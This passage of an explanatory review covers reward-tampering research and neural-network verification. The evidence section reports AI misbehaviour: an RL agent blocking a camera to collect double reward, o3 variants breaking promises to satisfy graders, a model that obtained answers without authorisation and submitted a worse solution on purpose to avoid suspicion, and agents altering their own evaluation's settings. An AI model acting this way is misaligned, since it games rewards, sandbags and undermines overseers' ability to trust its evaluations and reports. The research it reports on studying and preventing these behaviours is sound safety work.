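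In *direct learning*, the user's true wishes determine the reward. The agent never sees those wishes and has to infer them from feedback using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In the paper's smaller example, the agent has three time steps, and the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. The expert tells the truth, the fool always answers "rock", and the expert has just said "diamond". A standard agent that takes all feedback at face value can ask the fool and then gather a rock, for a certain reward of 1, or try twice for a diamond, for an expected reward of 0.5, so it asks the fool. A direct learner knows that the fool would have said "rock" in any case, so the answer does not change its estimate and asking earns it nothing.

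More generally, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect its beliefs to shift in a direction it has chosen, because the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief. It can still want better information, and the user would usually like it to. The weak point is the model of how feedback arises. The designer has to supply this model because the agent never observes the user's true wishes and so cannot check the model against them. If the designer had described the fool as truthful, an agent with no other evidence would be certain after meeting the fool that the user wanted rocks.

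*Counterfactual reward functions* use the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed some safe policy. To judge a plan, the agent predicts what would happen under it and infers the user's wishes from that. It then works out what feedback the safe policy would have produced, learns a reward function from that hypothetical feedback, and uses it to score the plan's results. If the safe policy never visits the fool, the agent gains nothing by bribing or misleading the fool. The method relies heavily on the agent's ability to predict events that never occur.

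The paper proposes *belief-based rewards*, called model-based rewards in 2019, to counter RF-input tampering. The reward function scores what the agent believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. The cleaning robot knows that a photograph in front of the camera does not tidy the room, so the photograph earns no reward. One worry is that the agent will deceive itself instead. To prevent this, the agent judges each plan by its current beliefs about what the plan would do, much as current-RF optimization judges plans by the current reward function. The agent currently knows that deceiving itself would not make the room any tidier, so it has no reason to do so.

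That answer treats the planner and its model of the world as one agent. In practice, planners often find errors in a learned model and choose plans that look good only because of those errors. The paper acknowledges this problem but treats it as more benign than reward tampering, because an agent misled by its own model usually becomes ineffective, while one that has taken control of its reward may remain very capable.

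### Objections

Flo, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, liked the diagrams but doubted that the remedy was feasible, because it seemed to need detailed knowledge of the rewards the agent would get in situations that never arise. This is not much of an obstacle when the reward function is a short program, since the agent can run it on imagined states. It is harder if the program takes camera images as input and the agent plans using its own internal representation. The paper suggests training the reward function on that representation or defining it over observations, though the second option makes the reward easier to fake.

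Flo also thought that current-RF optimization needs a very sharp distinction between changing the reward and changing the world, and that this distinction would be blurry in real problems. Rohin Shah, writing in the same issue, found it blurry even in the post's own example, a gridworld that borrows from *Baba Is You*. In that puzzle game, the rules are words on the board, and the player changes them by pushing the words. The post counts it as tampering when the agent moves the word "Reward" so that rocks become rewarding. Shah, who knew the game, would have called that a perfectly legitimate way to play.

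A commenter on the Alignment Forum made the related complaint that the model neatly labels the actions that affect goals, whereas in reality they would be a messy subset of all the actions that affect the world. Everitt disagreed, saying that the agent in the model chooses from ordinary actions, which change the environment and somehow lead to reward. The researchers label part of the environment the "reward function" to explain why the method works, but the method needs only query access.

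This answers the complaint about actions, but it doesn't seem to answer the one about the boundary. According to the 2019 paper, in an environment with a changeable reward function, query access amounts to telling the agent which part of the environment is the reward function. This is easy when the reward function is a program in a file, because somebody can copy the file. In *Baba Is You*, it depends on what one copies. A copy of the current rule, "diamonds are rewarding", gives no credit for moving the words, while a copy of the program that reads the rules off the board gives full credit, and an agent that uses it will push the words. Choosing between them means deciding what the designer intended, which is the point on which Shah disagreed with the post.

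Kumar, Uesato, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues returned to reward tampering in two papers in 2020. They hoped to show why the reply "but the agent maximized its given reward function" usually starts from the wrong framing. One forum reader welcomed their treatment of feedback as something that happens inside the world, but worried about relying on a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is, a weakness that direct learning shares.

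None of these designs supplies a good reward function. An agent using current-RF optimization optimizes the function it has, so the lift controller would keep trapping its passengers. Everitt's group suggested that a suitable reward function might lead a TI-ignoring agent to protect itself and keep its user in control, but left open whether anyone could specify one for a complex environment. Learning the reward function from people can also fail, because if the agent's feedback may be corrupt, in some cases no amount of data can distinguish the user's real wishes from the alternatives.

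Researchers later disputed whether an RL agent maximizes reward at all. Training strengthens whatever computations came before a reward, and some alignment researchers argue that the resulting network need not aim for reward, just as people need not aim to spread their genes. On that view, an agent that never encountered tampering in training has no particular reason to try it. Others replied that a sufficiently intelligent system will understand how its trainers score it, and may then find it useful to aim for the score. The question is partly empirical, and researchers have begun to test it.

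### Evidence from trained systems

Farquhar and colleagues built Camera Dropbox, a small test of sensor tampering, to evaluate MONA, their method of training an agent on immediate reward only. The agent moves blocks on a board under a camera. It should score with one block, but it can obstruct the camera and then score twice. An agent trained with ordinary RL learned to obstruct the camera. The MONA agent did not, because doing so brings reward only at a later step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses this environment for an independent reproduction, partly because its code is public and the cheating is easy to see.

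Like current-RF optimization, MONA removes a path to tampering, but it has a different drawback. A current-RF agent can still make long plans of its own, whereas a MONA agent learns only the long-term strategies that its overseer can recognize as good. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, and multi-step cheating can return if the overseer bases approval on how things turned out. Farquhar and his colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought had limited potential for harm.

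Camera Dropbox shows what a small agent will learn when tampering is easy. It is harder to tell whether large language models come to aim for high scores, because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do the task behave alike whenever the grader rewards the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

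The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, saved at different points in one RL run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while their behavior in conflicts that did not involve a grader changed comparatively little. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

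The gaps are more informative than the levels, because in the early version both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The strength of the trend also varied between tests, and a model may think about graders in one kind of task but not in another. Even so, the result counts against the view that RL leaves a model indifferent to reward. It also suggests that more training of the same kind may not help, because there is nothing to penalize when a model correctly guesses what the grader wants.

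Reward-seeking in this sense is not yet tampering, since the models did what they thought the grader would reward without altering the grader. Højmark and colleagues mention a case closer to tampering, which Anthropic reported in its documentation for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, some of its agents changed the settings of an evaluation they were undergoing.

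Current-RF optimization does not carry over easily to such models, because it needs an agent that scores its plans with a reward program it can query. A language model in use has no such program, only what it has learned about how people grade it. The obvious alternative is to keep the grader out of the model's reach. Everitt and colleagues considered isolating or encrypting the reward function in 2019, but they did not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

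## Testing, training and proving that a network meets a specification

Current-RF optimization assumes that someone has supplied a reward function worth optimizing. Kohli and colleagues likewise took a written requirement as given and asked how to check whether a network meets it. They discussed searching for violations, training networks to avoid them, and proving that there are none.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

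A test set would almost never include the altered photograph of a sloth that the network labels a race car, because somebody has to search for it. Nobody could check every small change to the photograph either. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. If each value could only stay the same or move one step up or down, the picture would have more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ variants, and an ordinary test set contains one of them.

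A network's error rate can be much higher in the worst case than on average. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a conventionally trained network that misread 0.65% of the handwritten digits in its test set. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network misread 99.57%.

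Random testing also works badly for rare accidents that involve no attacker. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagined a car maker for whom one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive it at least that far. For 95% confidence, it would need about 300 million miles without a crash.

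### Searching for an agent's failures

DeepMind's researchers developed two ways of finding such failures in RL agents with fewer trials. One is derivative-free optimization, in which a program repeatedly alters the agent's surroundings to reduce its reward. The program needs only the resulting reward, so nobody has to calculate how moving a wall would affect it.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched in this way over the layouts of three-dimensional mazes. The agents navigated as well as people on average, but the search found mazes in which they failed to reach the goal. Many of these mazes stayed difficult for the agents even after the researchers removed most of what would make a maze hard for a person. Random sampling almost never produced such a maze. Other agents, including some with quite different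 architectures, also failed in these mazes, which suggests that the failures came partly from the mazes they had all trained on.

Uesato's group instead trained a second network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent was to fail. But examples of failure were scarce. One agent, which had to keep a simulated humanoid upright, fell about once in 110,000 episodes by the end of training. Running it for another 300,000 episodes, as many as its whole training had taken, would have produced about three falls, far too few to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on records of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. To find a failure, they drew a batch of ordinary starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

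The researchers tested five humanoid agents and five agents that drove a simulated car. Hitting a wall counted as failure for the driving agents. The numbers of episodes to a first failure are medians.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
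| Time with the predictor, including its training | about 6 minutes | about 76 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows concern a harder task, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. A tester who deliberately chooses dangerous situations will overestimate the failure rate unless they correct for that choice. Suppose 1% of starting positions are awkward, and the agent falls from one in 100 of those and never from the others. Testing only awkward positions gives a failure rate of one in 100. Multiplying that by 1% gives the true rate, one in 10,000, with far fewer trials than random testing would need. Uesato and colleagues made the same correction with finer gradations of risk.

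The correction works badly if the predictor assigns a low risk to dangerous situations, because the tester will then rarely try them and will probably underestimate the failure rate. The method also assumes that a finished agent fails in much the same ways as its earlier versions did. That is plausible for falling over but less so for reward tampering, which an agent may discover only once it is fairly capable. In the OpenAI training run described earlier, the model's tendency to side with its grader grew during training, so a predictor built from early versions would have had few examples of this behaviour to learn from.

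A simpler method, rerunning the starting positions that had caused failures in training, typically found falls about ten times faster than random testing. It found none for one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those positions but could still fall from others.

### Training with interval bounds

Developers can train a network on the failures that a search finds. At each step of adversarial training, a program searches for the small change to a picture that most damages the network's answer, then trains the network to label the changed picture correctly. The network learns to resist that program, but a different one may still find changes that fool it. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a handwritten eight. A standard attack failed to make the network misclassify it in ten attempts of 200 steps each, but an exhaustive search then found a change within the same limits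 that made the network classify it as a two.

Interval bound propagation does not depend on any particular attack. It starts with a box that contains every permitted version of the input, and calculates for each layer of the network a box that contains everything the layer could produce. Each box has a centre μ and a radius r, which may differ from one coordinate to the next. If a layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds b, then

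new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is W with any minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because the worst case is the one in which all the changes push the output the same way.

Suppose a single unit has W = (1, −2) and b = 0.5, and its input is (1, 0.2), with each number free to move by 0.1. The new centre is 1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the new radius is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.8 and 1.4. Most networks follow such a layer with a step called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying the ReLU to the lower and upper limits of a box gives the limits of the next box. At the end, every label has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score for "nine" is above the highest score for every other digit, no permitted change can alter the label.

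The calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, so a program can repeat it throughout training. Gowal's group trained networks to minimize

κ × (error on the original picture) + (1 − κ) × (error on the worst-case scores)

where the worst-case scores combine the lowest possible score for the right label with the highest possible scores for the others. They began with κ at 1 and a box of radius zero, then slowly reduced κ to one half and enlarged the box. Without the gradual enlargement, the method worked much less well.

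The table compares networks trained in this way with conventionally trained ones. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet photographs of 1,000 kinds. The provable error rate is the share of test pictures for which nobody has proved that the network gives the right label after every permitted change.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary error, conventional training | Ordinary error, interval training | Provable error rate, interval training |
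|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.65% | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.65% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 16.66% | 50.51% | 67.96% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 48.84% | 84.04% | 93.87% |

These were good results for 2018. The best earlier figures that Gowal and colleagues cite for a single network were 3.67% and 19.32% on MNIST and 78.22% on CIFAR-10. For smaller changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, up to 2/255, an older method still did better. Training for a guarantee also greatly reduced accuracy outside MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network mislabelled half of all unaltered photographs, three times as many as a conventional network, which made it impractical for image recognition.

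Even on MNIST, training for a guarantee led to more errors under attack. With changes of up to 0.3, the interval-trained network got 6.12% of pictures wrong, against 3.73% for the adversarially trained one. But nobody could say how many more errors a stronger attack would cause in the adversarially trained network. Each guarantee also covers only one test picture and versions of it changed within the limit, so the network's accuracy on new pictures is still a statistical estimate.

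### Why the bounds can be loose

Interval bounds are always valid, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two units each copy the same number x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0. The interval calculation keeps a separate range for each copy and ignores that they are equal, so it allows one to be 0.1 while the other is −0.1 and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network this extra width builds up from layer to layer, until the final ranges overlap and can't be used to prove that the network meets the specification.

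Gowal and colleagues removed one source of this error by calculating the difference between two labels' scores directly in the last layer, instead of bounding each score separately. The larger improvement came from training, which changed the networks so that the simple bounds became more accurate. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, interval bounds alone gave a provable error rate of 8.21%, and a much slower solver that can give exact answers reduced it only to 8.05%. Researchers had generally expected to need more elaborate bounds. But the method requires training the network for this purpose, and interval bounds may be useless for a conventionally trained one.

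### Proof as a search for the largest violation

In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) wanted a method that would work regardless of how the network had been trained. They measured how much the network's output violates the specification for each permitted input. For a classifier, this is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. The specification holds if the largest value over all permitted inputs is below zero.

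Finding that largest value exactly can take exponential time, partly because a ReLU behaves differently for positive and negative inputs. If the bounds do not show which sign the input has, an exact solver may have to consider both cases, and 50 such units already allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Dvijotham's group instead computed an upper limit on the violation, which is enough to prove that the network meets the specification if the limit is below zero.

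They obtained the limit by duality, a standard technique in optimization. It lets the calculation break the network's equations, but charges a price for doing so. In the example of the two copies, call the copies u and v. The aim is to find the largest possible value of u − v, and the equations are u = x and v = x. With prices p and q, the calculation instead maximizes

u − v + p(x − u) + q(x − v)

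and lets u, v and x vary separately between −0.1 and 0.1. In the real network both brackets are zero, so for any prices the maximum is at least as large as the true answer. With both prices at zero it is 0.2, the same as the interval bound. With p = 0.5 and q = −0.5 it falls to 0.1, and with p = 1 and q = −1 everything cancels and the limit is exactly 0.

For a whole network, the Lagrange multipliers split the problem into small pieces that a computer can solve separately. The computer then adjusts the multipliers to lower the limit, and it can stop at any time with a valid limit. But if the network contains steps such as ReLUs, even the best multipliers may give a limit above the true maximum. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, meaning its proofs are always right but it fails to prove some true properties.

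Dvijotham and colleagues also tried specifications other than a stable label. In one experiment, they bounded how far the sum of a network's readings of two handwritten digits could be from the true sum if an attacker could divide a fixed amount of change between the digits. In another, a network predicted each day whether a software project on GitHub would reach 40 commits within 250 days, and they bounded how many times its prediction could flip if an attacker altered the inputs by up to 3%. They also ran an attack in both experiments. The true worst case lies between the worst failure the attack found and the limit they proved, and for the digit sums the two were close.

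### What should be verified?

Most of these experiments concern one specification, that small changes to a picture should not change its label. It is popular largely because it is easy to state, and it is a poor substitute for what people want from a classifier. If the specification requires only a constant label, a network that labels every picture a sloth satisfies it. Requiring the correct label rules this out, but somebody then has to supply that label, and the network can still fail on larger changes, such as the sloth turning its head.

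Making the box larger does not solve the problem. If every pixel may change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn a three and an eight into the same grey square, and no classifier could label both correctly. At some smaller size, a person could not meet the specification either, but the mathematics does not determine that size. Uesato and colleagues noted that several researchers had questioned the practical value of such boxes. They preferred simulated agents partly because the simulator can report whether the car has crashed.

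It is easy to leave something out of a specification, even for an ordinary program. A beginner who wants a program to sort a list may require only that each item in the output be smaller than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes the problem. A car cannot be defined so simply. Kohli gave Wiblin the example of telling a listener that a car has four wheels and can drive itself. When a child goes past with a four-wheeled scooter, the listener calls it a car, and the speaker explains that a car is bigger and that people can sit inside it. The explanation works because the speaker and listener share many concepts, and Kohli thought a key question was whether a machine understands them too.

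Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by specifying the whole system instead of the network inside it. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can require an automatic braking system to keep the car a minimum distance from any object. The difficulty is then in describing the road, because a proof needs a model of how other people will drive and walk, and it applies to real traffic only to the extent that the model is accurate.

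A learned model can also supply part of the specification. In a later talk, Chongli Qin of the DeepMind group described a network that judged whether people in photographs were smiling. The answer should not depend on skin tone, but no simple formula changes a person's skin tone in a picture. The researchers used a generative model, a network that produces images, to make the changes, and trained the smile classifier on the most damaging ones. The gap in accuracy between two skin-tone groups fell from 33% to 3.8%. This result is more useful than stability against invisible noise, but it is not a proof, because it covers only the changes that the generative model could produce. Qin also said that her group relied on others for a definition of fairness.

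### Neural-network verification in 2025 and 2026

Kohli and colleagues ended their post by hoping for AI systems that help to test and verify other AI systems, public tools with some standardization, specifications that cover more than small changes to images, and systems that learn specifications from people.

Public tools have advanced the most. Researchers now hold a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). All the teams used one standard format for networks and another for specifications. The organizers ran the programs on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to finalize their settings before they saw the final tests. The seventh competition, held in Lisbon in 2026, again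 compared the programs' speed and the scale they could handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2018, by contrast, research groups mostly chose their own networks and time limits when they compared methods.

The networks have also grown. The largest that Gowal's group trained for CIFAR-10 had 17 million parameters, and their ImageNet network had 8 million. The competition's benchmarks have since included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a program can verify a network. A large network can be verified if the box of inputs is small and the bounds determine whether nearly every ReLU is active or inactive. An exact solver can fail on a much smaller network if the bounds leave too many ReLUs undetermined. A benchmark result also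 covers only selected inputs and one stated property, so it does not verify the network as a whole.

These methods do not yet give useful guarantees for large language models. One difficulty is size, since these models have billions of parameters or more. Another is that a model generates its answer one word at a time, with each word depending on the earlier ones. A slight difference early on can therefore lead to an entirely different answer, and a proof would have to cover all the possibilities. One could try to prove that replacing a word in a question with a synonym leaves the next word of the answer unchanged, but this would not show that the answer was true or harmless.

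Developers of language models therefore depend mainly on adversarial testing, and often use one model to search for inputs that make another misbehave. This partly fulfils the hope that AI would help to test AI, though failing to find such inputs doesn't prove that there are none. Developers also train models on people's judgements of their answers, which is a way of learning a specification from partial guidance. But the learned specification is itself a neural network, and is wrong on some unusual inputs. A proof that a language model always satisfies it would guarantee the wrong behaviour on those inputs.
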